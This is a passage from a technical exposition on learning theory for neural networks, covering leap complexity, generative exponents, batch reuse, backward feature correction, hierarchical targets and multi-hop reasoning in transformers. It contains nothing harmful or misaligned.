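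x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ + … + x₁x₂⋯x₁₀,

which includes that same product as its last term. The network learned the terms in order of length. Abbe and colleagues also proved that a network can learn such targets in polynomial time, although their proof uses sparse random connections, neurons that square their input, and training of one neuron at a time.

*The merged-staircase property* (2022) introduced the looser definition. It allows x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂x₃, for example, because x₃ is the only new input in the last term.

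The leap extends this idea to targets with larger gaps between terms. For a given order of the terms, count how many new inputs each one adds and take the largest count. The leap is the smallest value that any order can achieve. Three examples show how it works:

- For x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃, taking the terms from left to right adds one input each time, so the leap is 1.
- For x₁ + x₁x₂x₃x₄, starting with x₁ leaves three new inputs for the other term. Starting with the longer term would add four at once, so the leap is 3.
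- For x₁x₂x₃ alone, all three inputs are new, so the leap is 3.

With Gaussian inputs, each new input counts as many times as the degree of its Hermite polynomial, so z³ − 3z has leap 3, the same as its information exponent. The two can differ when a target has several terms, because the information exponent describes only the signal at the start of training, while the leap also covers every later stage.

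The size of the gradients explains why a target with a four-input term can be as easy to learn as one with only a three-input term. At the start, each weight of a neuron is about 1/√d. If the target is x₁x₂x₃x₄ alone, the gradient for w₂ is proportional to w₁w₃w₄, or about d^(−3/2). If the target also contains x₁, w₁ quickly grows to about 1. The gradient for w₂ then rises to about w₃w₄, or 1/d, which is also its initial size when the target is x₁x₂x₃. In the full staircase, each new weight has a large gradient as soon as the network has learned the ones before it.

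### From one saddle point to the next

When a network trains on x₁ + x₁x₂x₃x₄, the loss drops twice. The network first learns the x₁ term, which accounts for half of the target's variance. It then reaches a saddle point, where the remaining error depends on three inputs whose weights are still tiny. The loss stays flat while those weights grow together. Once they are large enough, the output layer can use them to fit the remaining term, and the loss drops again.

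In *SGD learning on neural networks*, Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023) showed this with a longer example. They trained a two-layer network with 300 neurons on 100-bit inputs to learn a target with four terms: x₁, the product of the first five bits, the product of the first nine and the product of the first fourteen. The terms add 1, 4, 4 and 5 new inputs. The network learned them in that order, after plateaus of roughly d, d³, d³ and d⁴ steps.

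The longest plateau takes up most of the training time, so the largest leap matters far more than the number of terms. In d = 100 dimensions, learning the product of six inputs alone takes on the order of d⁵ steps, or 10 billion. Adding the product of the first three inputs to the target reduces this to d², or 10,000, and adding every intermediate product reduces it to d, or 100. These figures ignore constants and logarithmic factors. Kernel methods, which combine fixed features instead of learning new ones, do not benefit from the extra terms and need at least about d⁶ examples in all three cases.

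The plateaus became clearer as Abbe and colleagues added more irrelevant inputs. In another experiment, with 500 Gaussian inputs, a five-layer network got stuck on a plateau when learning z³ − 3z (up to scaling), but not when the target also included z.

A multi-index target depends on several hidden directions. *Deep Learning as Neural Low-Degree Filtering* (2026) describes a similar sequence for Gaussian multi-index targets with an information exponent of 2. A two-layer network that starts with small weights moves from saddle to saddle as it learns the main directions of a matrix of correlations between the target and pairs of inputs.

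A network can still have trouble fitting the target after it has found the relevant inputs. On x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ with Gaussian inputs, a two-layer network found all three inputs quickly but then had trouble fitting the terms. A five-layer network found a better fit sooner. The leap measures only how much training is needed to find the inputs, which is most of the training when only a few of very many inputs are relevant.

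### The conjecture about training time

Abbe and colleagues conjecture that the leap determines how long SGD takes. The conjecture covers inputs made up of independent Gaussian numbers or random ±1 bits, and targets that depend on a fixed number of hidden directions (or bits) as d grows. The network is fully connected, has a number of connections polynomial in d, and starts from random weights that favour no direction. It trains by online SGD on squared error. The number of steps that is both necessary and sufficient for a small error should then be about

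d^max(Leap − 1, 1),

up to logarithmic factors and a polynomial in 1/error. Each step uses one example, so this is also the number of examples. The paper's abstract gives a different formula, d^max(Leap, 2), because it counts total computation. Every step requires a gradient in d dimensions, which costs about d operations per neuron. A leap of 3 therefore means about d² steps and d³ operations.

The conjecture excludes a few exceptional choices of the terms' coefficients. For example, x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₁x₂x₃ has leap 1, but its three inputs are interchangeable. Their weights stay nearly equal as they grow, so the network needs many more steps to fit the last term. Slightly different coefficients would remove this symmetry.

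Gaussian inputs raise another problem, because their distribution has no preferred axes. The target z₁ + z₂ + z₁z₂ has leap 1 in these coordinates. In terms of u₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and u₂ = (z₁ − z₂)/√2, however, it equals

√2 u₁ + ½u₁² − ½u₂².

Here u₂ appears only as a square, so the leap is 2. A network whose random initialization favours no direction cannot benefit from the easier coordinates. Abbe and colleagues argue that the right measure for such a network is the largest leap over all rotations of the coordinates.

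The proof covers only part of the conjecture. It applies to two-layer networks with smooth activation functions and Gaussian inputs, where the first layer is trained before the second and the size of the weights is limited. The relevant directions must be individual inputs, and the main theorem is for nested terms, each of which contains the one before it and adds a leap of at least 2. Under these conditions, the first layer finds all the relevant inputs within about d^(Leap−1) steps. The proof that the network then fits the whole target covers a still smaller class. With a fixed learning rate, the theorem also overestimates the length of the shorter plateaus. The experiments with the four-term target used ordinary SGD on both layers and matched the predicted lengths more closely.

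The evidence that gradient descent needs this many steps is also incomplete. Abbe and colleagues proved lower bounds for learners that receive only noisy averages of the label multiplied by some function of the input. Such a learner needs about d^Leap queries for ±1 inputs, but for Gaussian inputs they proved a lower bound of only d^(Leap/2). Barzilai and Shamir's bound applies to SGD itself, but it depends on the information exponent, so it is weak for a target with an easy first term and a large leap later.

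### What changes when training reuses examples

Part of this hardness comes from how the learner uses its labels. With squared error, the part of the average gradient that depends on the label has the form

average of y × (a function of x),

so the label enters only as itself, never as y² or y³. Take y = z³ − 3z, where z = θ·x. The average of yz is 3 − 3 = 0, so there is no linear signal about the hidden direction. But the average of y³z is 324, so a learner that cubed its labels would have a strong signal from the start, and the information exponent would fall from 3 to 1.

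Damian, Pillaud-Vivien and colleagues (2024), in *Computational-Statistical Gaps in Gaussian Single-Index Models*, defined the generative exponent as the lowest information exponent that any transformation of the labels can achieve. For polynomials it is never more than 2, and it equals 2 only for even ones, such as z². The information exponent can be infinite when the generative exponent is finite. For example, if the label is z multiplied by independent Gaussian noise with mean zero, its average is zero for every z, so ordinary regression learns nothing. Squaring the labels makes their average proportional to z², which gives a generative exponent of 2.

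Only more specialised functions have a high generative exponent. The exponent is 4 for z²e^(−z²), and Damian and colleagues constructed smooth functions with any given exponent. They also proved that efficient SQ learners need about d^max(k*/2, 1) examples, where k* is the generative exponent, and found an algorithm that needs only about that many.

Gradient descent can transform labels without anyone changing the loss, simply by using the same examples twice. Consider a neuron with activation function σ and weights that start at zero. A step with learning rate η on the example (x, y) moves the weights to ησ′(0)yx, where σ′ is the slope of σ. If the next step uses the same example, the neuron's input is now ησ′(0)|x|²y, which is proportional to the label. The second gradient is therefore

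yσ′(cy)x, with c = ησ′(0)|x|²,

ignoring the network's own output in the error. This contains a nonlinear function of y whenever σ′ is not constant. On a fresh example the effect would be much weaker, since two random inputs have an inner product of only about √d, while |x|² is about d.

Dandi, Troiani and colleagues (2024), in *The Benefits of Reusing Batches for Gradient Descent in Two-Layer Networks*, proved that two steps on the same batch of order-d examples can find a hidden direction that online SGD would take far longer to find. In their simulation with z³ − 3z in 5,000 dimensions and a batch of 15,000 examples, gradient descent on a reused batch reached a clear overlap with the hidden direction in two steps, while training on fresh batches learned nothing in the same time. Their result also covers multi-index targets without the staircase property.

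Reuse does not help within a fixed number of steps when the target is an even function, such as z⁴ − 6z² + 3. Positive and negative overlaps are then equally good, and no transformation of the labels produces a linear signal. Training therefore takes longer as d grows, but it does not necessarily require many more examples.

Lee, Oko and colleagues (2024) showed in *Neural network learns low-dimensional polynomials with SGD near the information-theoretic limit* that a two-layer network can learn any single-index polynomial, including polynomials that are even functions, from about d examples, up to logarithmic factors. For other functions, they proved that d^max(k*−1, 1) examples are enough. Like Abbe and colleagues, they trained the layers separately. They also used specially chosen activation functions. In an experiment with ordinary ReLU neurons, a network that reused its data learned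 z³ − 3z from a number of examples roughly proportional to d. Online SGD failed to find the direction even with on the order of d² examples.

For k* > 2, Lee and colleagues' guarantee still requires more than the d^(k*/2) examples that the best known algorithm needs. *Can Neural Networks Achieve Optimal Computational-statistical Tradeoff?* (2026) examines whether two-layer networks can close that gap.

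Abbe and colleagues had separately conjectured that training with reused examples needs about d^max(Leap/2, 1) examples. The results of Dandi, Lee and their colleagues disproved this. The conjecture about online SGD still stands, because online SGD uses each example only once.

### Why parity stays hard

Transforming the labels does not make parity easier to learn. If y is always −1 or 1, any transformation T(y) can be written as a + by for constants a and b, so no choice of T produces a signal at a lower degree. For example, cubing the labels leaves them unchanged, and squaring them turns every label into 1.

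The same argument applies to later plateaus. The target x₁ + x₁x₂x₃x₄ has three possible values, −2, 0 and 2, so transforming the labels can change which inputs they depend on. Squaring them gives 2 + 2x₂x₃x₄, which no longer depends on x₁ but still leaves three inputs to find at once. Even a learner that already knows x₁ can get only the parity of the other three inputs from the label. The leap of 3 in this example is therefore not caused by using squared error or by seeing each example only once.

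*The Generative Leap* (Damian, Lee and Bruna, 2025) extends the generative exponent to Gaussian targets with several hidden directions. After a learner finds some of the directions, it can use them together with the label to look for the rest. Each stage has a degree, which is the lowest at which some function of the label and the directions already found reveals a new direction. The generative leap k* is the largest of these degrees.

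For the Gaussian version of parity, where the label is the sign of z₁z₂⋯zᵣ, the generative leap is r. For polynomials, intersections of half-spaces and ReLU networks with a fixed number of hidden directions, the generative leap is at most 2. Damian and colleagues found an algorithm that recovers the hidden directions from about d^max(k*/2, 1) examples. For parity with six hidden directions, it needs about d³ examples, compared with d⁵ for online SGD. They also proved a lower bound for tests that compute low-degree polynomials of the data, which is evidence that no efficient noise-tolerant algorithm can do better. Their algorithm builds a large matrix from pairs of examples and takes its main directions, so the result does not show that ordinary network training can do as well.

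Parity's difficulty is also fragile. Damian and colleagues proved that almost any linear change to the hidden directions reduces the generative leap of a noiseless target to 2 or less. *Optimal scaling laws in learning hierarchical multi-index models* (2026) describes targets with exponents above 2 as mostly carefully constructed examples. *Neural Networks Learn Generic Multi-Index Models Near Information-Theoretic Limit* (2025) proves that neural networks can learn targets when the exponent is 2 and a single transformation of the labels reveals all the directions, so that no direction has to be learned before another.

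A low exponent does not make a target easy in every respect, because the formulas leave out constants that depend on the number of hidden directions. Damian and colleagues give the example

y = z₁² + … + zᵣ₋₁² + sign(z₁z₂⋯zᵣ).

The squares quickly reveal the space that contains the first r − 1 directions, but not the individual directions within it. Damian and colleagues conjecture that the number of examples needed to find the last direction grows only linearly with d but exponentially with r. If the number of hidden directions grows as a power of d, the resources needed for learning can grow as a high power of d even for SQ learners that transform their labels, as *Learning sum of diverse features* (2024) proves for sums of single-direction functions.

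*A Noise Sensitivity Exponent Controls Large Statistical-to-Computational Gaps* (2026) finds that efficient algorithms can still need far more data than an exhaustive search for targets with a generative exponent of 2. This can happen when the labels are noisy, or when the learner has to tell several hidden features apart instead of finding only the space they span.

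## How deep networks train several layers of features together

For the targets in the previous section, a network spends most of its training finding the relevant inputs or directions. Other targets need features built from other features, as when an image classifier combines edges into shapes and shapes into objects. A higher layer can't learn to recognise shapes until the layer below detects edges reasonably well. But gradient descent improves the edge detectors only as far as they help the network's output, and much of that help depends on a higher layer that hasn't yet learned to use them.

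One way to train a deep network is to train the lowest layer first, freeze it, and then train the next one. Theorists often assume this procedure because it is easier to analyse. In practice, people usually train all the layers at once, so the lower layers have to learn good features while the higher layers are still poorly trained.

### A simple part and a part built on it

Allen-Zhu and Li (2019), in *What Can ResNet Learn Efficiently, Going Beyond Kernels?*, studied targets of the form

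H(x) = F(x) + αG(F(x)).

F is the base signal, G(F) is the composite signal, and α is a number below 1 that reduces the composite signal's contribution. The network has two hidden layers. The first layer's output goes into the second layer and also, through a residual connection, directly to the network's output. The first layer can therefore reduce the loss by learning F alone. The second layer then receives an approximate F and only has to learn G.

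Suppose F picks out k of the d inputs and G multiplies them together. For a fixed α, the network needs a number of examples proportional to d, while any kernel method needs on the order of dᵏ examples.

However, the proof cannot guarantee a squared error below about α⁴. The composite signal distorts the first layer as it trains, so this layer learns F only to within about α, and its error carries over to the second layer. With α = 0.1 and ignoring constants, the guaranteed squared error is about 0.0001, compared with about 0.01 for a network that learned only F.

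### How a higher layer corrects a lower one

The next paper removed this limit. Allen-Zhu and Li (2020), in *Backward Feature Correction*, showed that learning the higher layer can repair the features below it. They explain the process with the target

x₁⁴ + x₂⁴ + α[(x₁⁴ + x₃)² + (x₂⁴ + x₄)²],

where α is small. The network starts from the inputs and their squares and has two trainable layers, each of which squares weighted sums of what it receives. The lower layer can produce polynomials of degree 4, and the higher layer polynomials of degree 8. Ideally, the lower layer would learn x₁⁴ and x₂⁴, and the higher layer would combine them with x₃ and x₄. Training gets there in several steps:

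1. The lower layer fits as much of the target as it can. It cannot represent the degree-8 part, so it bends its own features to imitate that part. For some input distributions, the best fit is (x₁² + αx₃²)² + (x₂² + αx₄²)², which is wrong by about α.
2. The higher layer uses these slightly wrong features to fit the rest of the target. The factor α also scales down its mistakes, so an error of size α in its inputs changes the output by only about α².
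3. The unexplained part of the target has now shrunk from about α to about α². The lower layer gains less by imitating it, and its features move to something like (x₁² + α²x₃²)² + (x₂² + α²x₄²)².
4. Better lower features allow the higher layer to improve further, which again reduces the distortion below.

With α = 0.1, the error in the lower features falls from about 0.1 to 0.01, then to 0.001, and so on. In real training these steps overlap. A simplified calculation shows why α has to be small. If the lower features have an error e, the next round leaves an error of about cαe, where c measures how strongly the higher layer reacts to errors in its inputs. The errors shrink only if cα is below 1.

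There is another obstacle, which correction does not solve. The loss depends on the sum x₁⁴ + x₂⁴, and the lower layer can produce this sum from the wrong pieces:

x₁⁴ + x₂⁴ = ⅕(x₁² + 2x₂²)² + ⅕(2x₁² − x₂²)².

A lower layer with these two neurons fits the first part of the target perfectly, but no quadratic function of x₃, x₄ and the neurons' outputs gives the second part. If the lower layer has three or more neurons that start from different random weights, it still produces the right sum, and the higher layer can recover x₁⁴ and x₂⁴ by combining the neurons' outputs.

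### The target class and the guarantee

The theorem covers targets with L layers, in which layer ℓ squares weighted sums of earlier layers and so has degree 2^ℓ. The target adds up the outputs of all the layers from the second upwards, with a weight α_ℓ on each layer. The main condition is what Allen-Zhu and Li call an information gap: each weight must be much smaller than the one before. In the version they state in full,

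α_{ℓ+1}/α_ℓ ≤ d^(−1/C^ℓ)

for a constant C. The layers must also become much narrower with height, some connections must skip a layer, and the inputs must follow a Gaussian or a similar distribution.

Under these conditions, a variant of SGD reaches any error ε with a number of examples and a running time polynomial in d/ε. Even for a rough fit, kernel methods need a number of examples that grows like d to a power proportional to 2ᴸ, where L is the number of layers. L may increase with d, but only more slowly than log log d, which is about 2.6 for a million inputs. The theorem therefore has little bearing on networks with dozens of layers.

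A further theorem describes the correction itself. Once the first ℓ layers fit the target to within ε, the squared error of the features in a lower layer j is at most about

(α_{ℓ+1}² + ε²)/α_j².

The first term is the strength of the next layer up, which the network has not learned yet. Learning that layer replaces α_{ℓ+1} with the smaller α_{ℓ+2}, so the bound improves for every layer below.

The algorithm in the proof adds layers in stages but keeps training the earlier ones. It also uses extra penalties on the weights and a one-time matrix decomposition to initialise part of each new layer. Allen-Zhu and Li argue, without a proof, that strict layer-by-layer training probably fails on these targets because nothing would correct the lower layers after they are frozen.

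### Joint and layer-by-layer training on images

Allen-Zhu and Li tested how much correction matters in practice. They trained the first nine convolutional layers of a 34-layer network on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, then froze some of those layers and trained all the others.

| Layers frozen after the first phase | Final accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 to 9 | 69.8% |
| 1 to 7 | 72.3% |
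| 1 to 5 | 76.2% |
| 1 to 3 | 78.6% |
| 1 only | 79.9% |
| None | 79.3% |

Freezing all nine lowered accuracy by almost 10 percentage points, and recovering the full accuracy required adjusting about eight of them. The adjustments were small. On average, a neuron's weights before and after correction had a cosine similarity of 0.965, compared with 0.051 between the trained weights and their random starting values. This fits the theory, in which the lower layers are already nearly right and need only a local correction.

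Strict layer-by-layer training did worse still. In moderately wide networks, accuracy stopped improving after about the third layer. Adding layers in stages while continuing to train the earlier ones worked almost as well as training every layer from the start, so freezing the earlier layers caused the harm, rather than the order in which the layers began to learn.

These experiments show that features trained for immediate use are not the best for later layers. They don't establish that the correction removes imitations of higher-level signals, as it does in the polynomial example. A layer trained alone may also discard information that has no immediate use but a later layer would need.

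### When the information gap disappears

Allen-Zhu and Li argue that an information gap is natural in image classification, because few images require the deepest features. On CIFAR-10, a network with two hidden layers classified more than 75 percent of images correctly, while increasing the depth from 7 to 8 raised accuracy by less than 1 percentage point.

In their 2019 paper, Allen-Zhu and Li tested what happens when the base signal is no stronger than the composite signal. The inputs were 30 random bits, each −1 or 1. The base signal consisted of 15 products of two bits, and the composite signal multiplied four of these products together. They kept the strength of the composite signal at 0.3 and varied that of the base signal, β, from 0 to 1. The three-layer residual network learned both signals when the base signal was stronger, but learning the composite signal became practically impossible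 when the base signal was equally strong or weaker.

This is unsurprising at β = 0, where the target is a parity of eight bits. But for any β above zero, the target contains every pair, so its leap is 2 when the terms of all its outputs are counted together. The leap therefore doesn't capture everything that matters when data is limited. A likely explanation is that the composite signal acts as noise until the network has learned the pairs, which makes a weak base signal hard to detect.

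This was one small synthetic task, so it does not establish that every hierarchical target needs a gap. Work on a different class of targets shows that some do not need one.

### Hierarchical polynomials

Wang, Nichani and Lee (2023), in *Learning Hierarchical Polynomials with Three-Layer Neural Networks*, studied targets of the form g(p(x)), where p is a polynomial of degree k in d Gaussian inputs and g is a polynomial of degree q in one variable. The target does not contain p as a separate term that the network could fit first. Even so, a three-layer network can learn the target from about d^k examples, roughly as many as it would need to learn p alone, while kernel methods need about d^(kq).

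The lower feature is still visible because p is a sum of many independent pieces, which makes its values approximately Gaussian. Suppose that p has variance 1 and the target is p³. As with a single direction, the target splits into two uncorrelated parts,

p³ = (p³ − 3p) + 3p.

The first part is almost uncorrelated with every polynomial of degree k or less. The best degree-k approximation to the target is therefore close to 3p, and a network that fits this approximation learns the lower feature, p. In this example, the 3p term makes up about 60 percent of the target's variance. Once the network has learned p, learning g is a one-dimensional problem that needs very few examples.

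In general, the size of the trace is the average slope of g on Gaussian inputs. The theorem requires this average to be nonzero, meaning that g has information exponent 1. For g(z) = z² − 1, the average slope is zero, so gradient descent cannot learn p this way.

In the proof, the first layer stays at its random starting weights and the next two parts of the network train one after the other. In experiments, Wang and colleagues trained all the weights together with Adam. With k = q = 3 and d between 16 and 40 inputs, the network needed roughly d³ examples, and its intermediate feature became almost perfectly correlated with p. For 40 inputs, d³ is 64,000, and the d⁹ scaling of a kernel method gives about 260 trillion.

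Dandi, Pesce and colleagues (2025), in *The Computational Advantage of Depth*, extended this approach to targets whose first layer also has to be learned. In their main example, the target depends on √d hidden directions among d inputs. It applies a cubic polynomial to each direction, adds up the results to give a single number h, and outputs a squashed version of h. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, they predict:

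| Method | Examples needed | For d = 1,000 | What it learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel method | d² | 1 million | The quadratic part |
| Two-layer network | d^1.5 | 32,000 | A cubic approximation |
| Two-layer network | d³ | 1 billion | The next terms |
| Three-layer network | d^1.5 | 32,000 | The whole function |

Each layer reduces the size of the problem for the next. After the first layer finds the hidden directions, the second works with √d numbers instead of d. After the second layer finds h, the last works with only one. A two-layer network gets only the first of these reductions.

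The main theorem again applies to layers trained separately, with a specially rescaled gradient step for the second layer. Dandi and colleagues report that simulations with ordinary joint training suggest the same mechanism. For deeper targets, they proved only that a layer can learn a single new feature when the layers below it are already perfect. Unlike backward feature correction, this theory does not explain how a higher layer would improve a lower one.

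The theorem also requires the final function to have information exponent 1. Dandi and colleagues give an example that breaks this condition, the label sign(h₁h₂h₃), which is a parity of three hidden features rather than of input bits. They expect reusing batches to relax the condition for other targets, but transforming the labels does not make a parity easier to learn.

### The random hierarchy model

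The polynomial theories rely on smooth functions and mostly Gaussian inputs. *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues, 2023) instead uses discrete symbols, in a task that resembles a simple grammar. Each class label can expand into any of m groups of s high-level symbols. Each of these symbols can expand into any of m groups of s lower-level symbols, and so on for L levels. The rules are random, except that no two symbols can produce the same group. The network receives only the lowest level, a string of sᴸ symbols, and must predict the class.

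Groups that stand for the same higher symbol are synonyms. A network that recognises the synonyms at the lowest level can replace each group by one symbol, which makes the string s times shorter. Repeating this L times gives the class. With n classes, deep convolutional networks needed about

P ≈ n mᴸ

training examples. For 8 classes, 8 synonyms per symbol, groups of two and three levels, this is about 4,100 of the 16.8 million possible strings. Adding a level multiplies the number of examples by m. Two-layer networks needed a number proportional to all the possible strings.

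The formula follows from counting how often each low-level group appears with each class. Because the rules are random, some groups are slightly more common in one class than in another, and synonyms share the same pattern of frequencies. If each symbol can take v values, the relative size of these differences is about

√(mv/mᴸ),

because every additional level averages over m more choices. With P examples, the relative size of the random error in the counts is about

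√(nmv/P).

The two are equal when P = n mᴸ. With fewer examples, noise hides the differences, so the network cannot learn which groups are synonyms.

Deep networks learned to ignore synonyms at all levels once they had about this many examples. By the same calculation, the levels may be learned together because once the network merges the lowest-level synonyms, one fewer level separates the remaining symbols from the label. Their correlations with it are then stronger, so the existing data are more than enough to learn the next level.

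Cagnetta and colleagues then changed the rules so that every low-level group was equally common in every class. The data still had a hierarchy and the networks' architecture still matched it, but their error stayed close to that of random guessing, even when the training set contained more than 90 percent of all possible strings. *Breaking the Curse of Dimensionality in Deep Neural Networks* (2023) calls this kind of task a Homogeneous Features Model, and its simplest version is a parity function.

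The theory behind the formula analyses only one gradient step on a single group of symbols, not the full training of a deep network, and it predicts the number of distinct examples needed rather than the length of a plateau. As a rough check on real data, Cagnetta and colleagues assumed three levels and 5 to 15 synonyms for CIFAR-10, which gives about 1,000 to 30,000 examples. This is comparable to what modern networks need, but Cagnetta and colleagues chose the numbers of levels and synonyms as plausible values and did not measure them.

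### A trace of every level in the label

In all these theories, depth makes learning efficient only if the label carries some signal about each level of features before the network has learned the higher levels. Allen-Zhu and Li's targets include the output of each level directly. In hierarchical polynomials, the signal is the part of the target that is proportional to the lower feature. In the random hierarchy model, it is a small difference in frequency between classes. The staircase property expresses a similar requirement for products of inputs.

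The theories differ on which level is hardest to detect. With an information gap, the signal is strongest at the lowest level and weakest at the top. In the random hierarchy model, the lowest level has the weakest signal because it is separated from the label by the largest number of random choices. The random hierarchy model seems closer to the case where a network is trained on a skill only through its final answers, and each additional step can make the first one harder to learn.

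By this standard, the induction circuit can be easy or hard to learn, depending on the data. The previous-token head gets a strong training signal on its own in ordinary text, but only a weak one in a lookup task with random tokens.

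## Multi-hop reasoning and function composition in transformers

Some questions take several lookups in a row, each starting from the answer to the one before. Each lookup is called a hop, and a k-hop question needs k of them. Suppose Ana reports to Ben, Ben to Cho, and Cho to Dev. "Who is Ana's manager's manager's manager?" is then a three-hop question. The first hop goes from Ana to Ben, the second from Ben to Cho, and the third from Cho to Dev.

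Neither Ben nor Cho appears in the question. A model that must answer without writing out the steps has to find both inside the network. If training rewards only the final answer, the first lookup helps only once the later ones use its result. In the induction circuit, too, each step depends on the one before, although the circuit performs just one hop.

### Fewer layers than hops

A transformer could use one layer per hop and follow the chain from Ana onwards. It can also manage with far fewer layers, because attention works at all positions at once. If the input lists every person and every position can read every other, each layer can double the distance covered:

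| Position | After layer 1 | After layer 2 | After layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Ben | Cho | Eli |
| Ben | Cho | Dev | – |
| Cho | Dev | Eli | – |
| Dev | Eli | – | – |

In the first layer, each person's position retrieves the name of that person's manager. In the second, each position attends to the position of the person it just retrieved and copies the result stored there, so Ana's position copies "Cho" from Ben's. In the third, Ana's position copies "Eli" from Cho's position, which already holds the result two hops ahead of Cho. For the three-hop question, the third layer would instead copy Cho's one-hop result, "Dev".

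Wang, Nichani and colleagues (2025) prove in *Learning Compositional Functions with Transformers from Easy-to-Hard Data* that log₂k + 1 layers are enough for a k-hop task of this kind when k is a power of two. Five layers are therefore enough for 16 hops, and eleven for 1,024. They build on work by Sanford and colleagues, who showed that depth must grow at least logarithmically with the number of hops on a similar task if a well-known conjecture about parallel computing holds. A fairly shallow transformer can thus represent a long chain of lookups, but Sanford and colleagues found that gradient descent had trouble learning their task unless the training data included questions with fewer hops.

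### Why full-length examples reveal so little

Wang, Nichani and colleagues study a task in which half of the links are in the input and the network has to learn the other half. In their example, the prompt includes the facts that John plays quarterback and that the football game is on Sunday, and the question is what day John plays. The network has to get the missing link, that a quarterback plays football, from its weights.

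Formally, there are N items and k hidden permutations π₁, …, πₖ, each a fixed rearrangement of the items. Every input supplies k more permutations σ₁, …, σₖ, chosen at random, and a starting item x. The network has to output

σₖ(πₖ(… σ₂(π₂(σ₁(π₁(x)))) …)).

Each hop applies one hidden permutation and one visible one. On the order of kN ln N examples contain enough information to identify the hidden permutations. But any statistical query learner needs either N^(ck) queries or averages precise to about N^(−ck), for some constant c. By the usual conversion from precision to sample size, a learner that makes only polynomially many queries needs a number of examples exponential in k.

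To see why, compare the true hidden permutations with a guess. Wang, Nichani and colleagues measure their correlation as the probability that both give the same answer, minus the 1/N expected by chance. This works out to

(1 − 1/N) · (m₁ − 1)/(N − 1) · … · (mₖ − 1)/(N − 1),

where mᵢ is the number of items on which the guess for πᵢ is right. A correct permutation contributes a factor of 1. A random wrong one is right about one item on average, so its factor is usually either zero or about 1/(N − 1) in size. With ten items and every factor at 1/9, the correlation is about 1 in 7,300 for four hops and 1 in 48 million for eight.

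The signal for each hidden permutation is tiny until the network has learned the others, as in the product model of plateaus. Wang, Nichani and colleagues compare the task with sparse parity. A shallow network can represent a parity, but theorists believe that tasks like this one require depth that grows with log k.

### A curriculum of one, two, four and more hops

Shorter questions remove most of these small factors. The curriculum that Wang, Nichani and colleagues analyse doubles the number of hops at each stage:

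1. On one-hop examples, the first layer learns the hidden permutations. For each item, it learns to attend to the place in the input that shows where the next visible permutation leads.
2. On two-hop examples, the second layer learns to join two neighbouring one-hop results.
3. On four-hop examples, the third layer learns to join two two-hop results, and the pattern continues until the last stage reaches k hops.

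Each stage takes one large gradient step on the attention weights and then one on the output weights. The layers below already supply the results that the new layer has to join, so it only has to learn to join them. Training on k⁴N⁶ examples is enough, up to constant and logarithmic factors. Doubling the number of hops, k, multiplies this number by 16, whereas it would square a requirement of the form N^(ck).

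The proof also makes the task easier in other ways. The matrices that determine what each head copies have the right values from the start, and each layer writes its result to a separate part of the residual stream. The network therefore only has to learn where to attend. In the clamping experiments on induction circuits, copying was one of the parts that caused a delay, so the theorem leaves out some of the difficulty an ordinary transformer faces.

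Wang, Nichani and colleagues also prove that the layers can learn in order without anyone scheduling the stages, if the training data mixes questions of 1, 2, 4, …, k hops. Until a layer has learned its step, it attends to all positions equally and passes on an average with no useful information. In an idealised version of training, the layer above therefore gets a gradient of exactly zero, and each gradient step trains the next layer up.

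Small experiments with five items were consistent with both theorems. A five-layer network learned 16 hops through the staged curriculum, and a four-layer network learned eight hops from the mixture. In a further test, an ordinary transformer trained with Adam learned the four-hop task from 100,000 examples of one, two and four hops, but it did not learn the task when all its training examples had four hops.

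### Heads that build on earlier heads

Muşat (2024), in *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers*, studied a version in which every link is in the input. Each input contains four chains of items, split into pairs of neighbours. The network receives the first item of each chain and must find the item D steps along, so D = 1 is the ordinary induction task. The items are new random vectors in every input, so the network cannot memorise links.

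Muşat compared training transformers to output only the last item of each chain with training them to output every item along the chain at once. For each target, Muşat trained 64 transformers with one to eight layers for 10,000 steps.

Networks trained to output only the last item failed in every run at D = 3, however many layers they had. Their final squared error stayed above 0.7, compared with about 1 for always outputting zero. This plateau lasted more than 10,000 steps, but it might have ended with longer training. Networks that also had to output the intermediate items were trained on longer chains, with D = 5, and learned them if they had enough layers. In each of these runs, the error fell first for the item one step along the chain, then for the item two steps along, and so on.

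Muşat then followed the attention heads of a 24-layer transformer with one head per layer as it learned four-step chains. After about 450 epochs of slow progress, an induction circuit suddenly formed in layers 14 and 21 and found the first item. A head in layer 22 soon reused this circuit to find the second. Heads in layers 23 and 24 later built on the earlier heads to find the third and fourth. The last head took much longer to appear than the one before it, possibly because it required larger changes to the existing circuit.

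This circuit extends the chain one item at a time instead of doubling its reach at each layer. In three smaller transformers trained on three-step chains, every circuit used four heads, although three would have been enough. Gradient descent seems to add whatever head improves the next target, even when a shorter circuit exists. The targets included every item on the chain, so the next improvement was always one hop further.

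### How much data each extra hop needs

The links can also be facts that the network has to memorise during training. In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, Yao, Du and colleagues (2025) trained the smallest GPT-2 architecture from scratch on invented people and relations. The training text contained a profile of every person, with sentences such as "Jennifer's instructor is Robert", and questions such as "Who is the teacher of the instructor of Jennifer?" The model had to answer immediately, and the test questions combined the same facts in new ways.

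In the larger dataset, 500 people formed five groups of 100. Everyone in the first four groups had 20 relations, each leading to someone in the next group. The smaller dataset had 250 people and ten relations. For longer chains, Yao and colleagues used up to 100 times as many training questions as for two-hop chains. The table shows the smallest training sets they found that gave at least 80 percent accuracy on new questions.

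| Dataset | Hops | Possible questions | Training questions needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger | 2 | 40,000 | 20,000 or fewer |
| Larger | 3 | 800,000 | 200,000 |
| Larger | 4 | 16 million | 2 million |
| Smaller | 2 | 5,000 | 4,000 or fewer |
| Smaller | 3 | 50,000 | 20,000 |
| Smaller | 4 | 500,000 | 80,000 |

Each extra hop multiplied the number of training questions the model needed by about ten in the larger dataset and by four or five in the smaller one. Yao and colleagues describe this growth as exponential, but two to four hops is a short range to establish a trend, and they tested only a few training set sizes. Accuracy rose abruptly as the training set grew. In the larger dataset, the model got 6 percent right with half the four-hop questions it needed and 100 percent with the full number.

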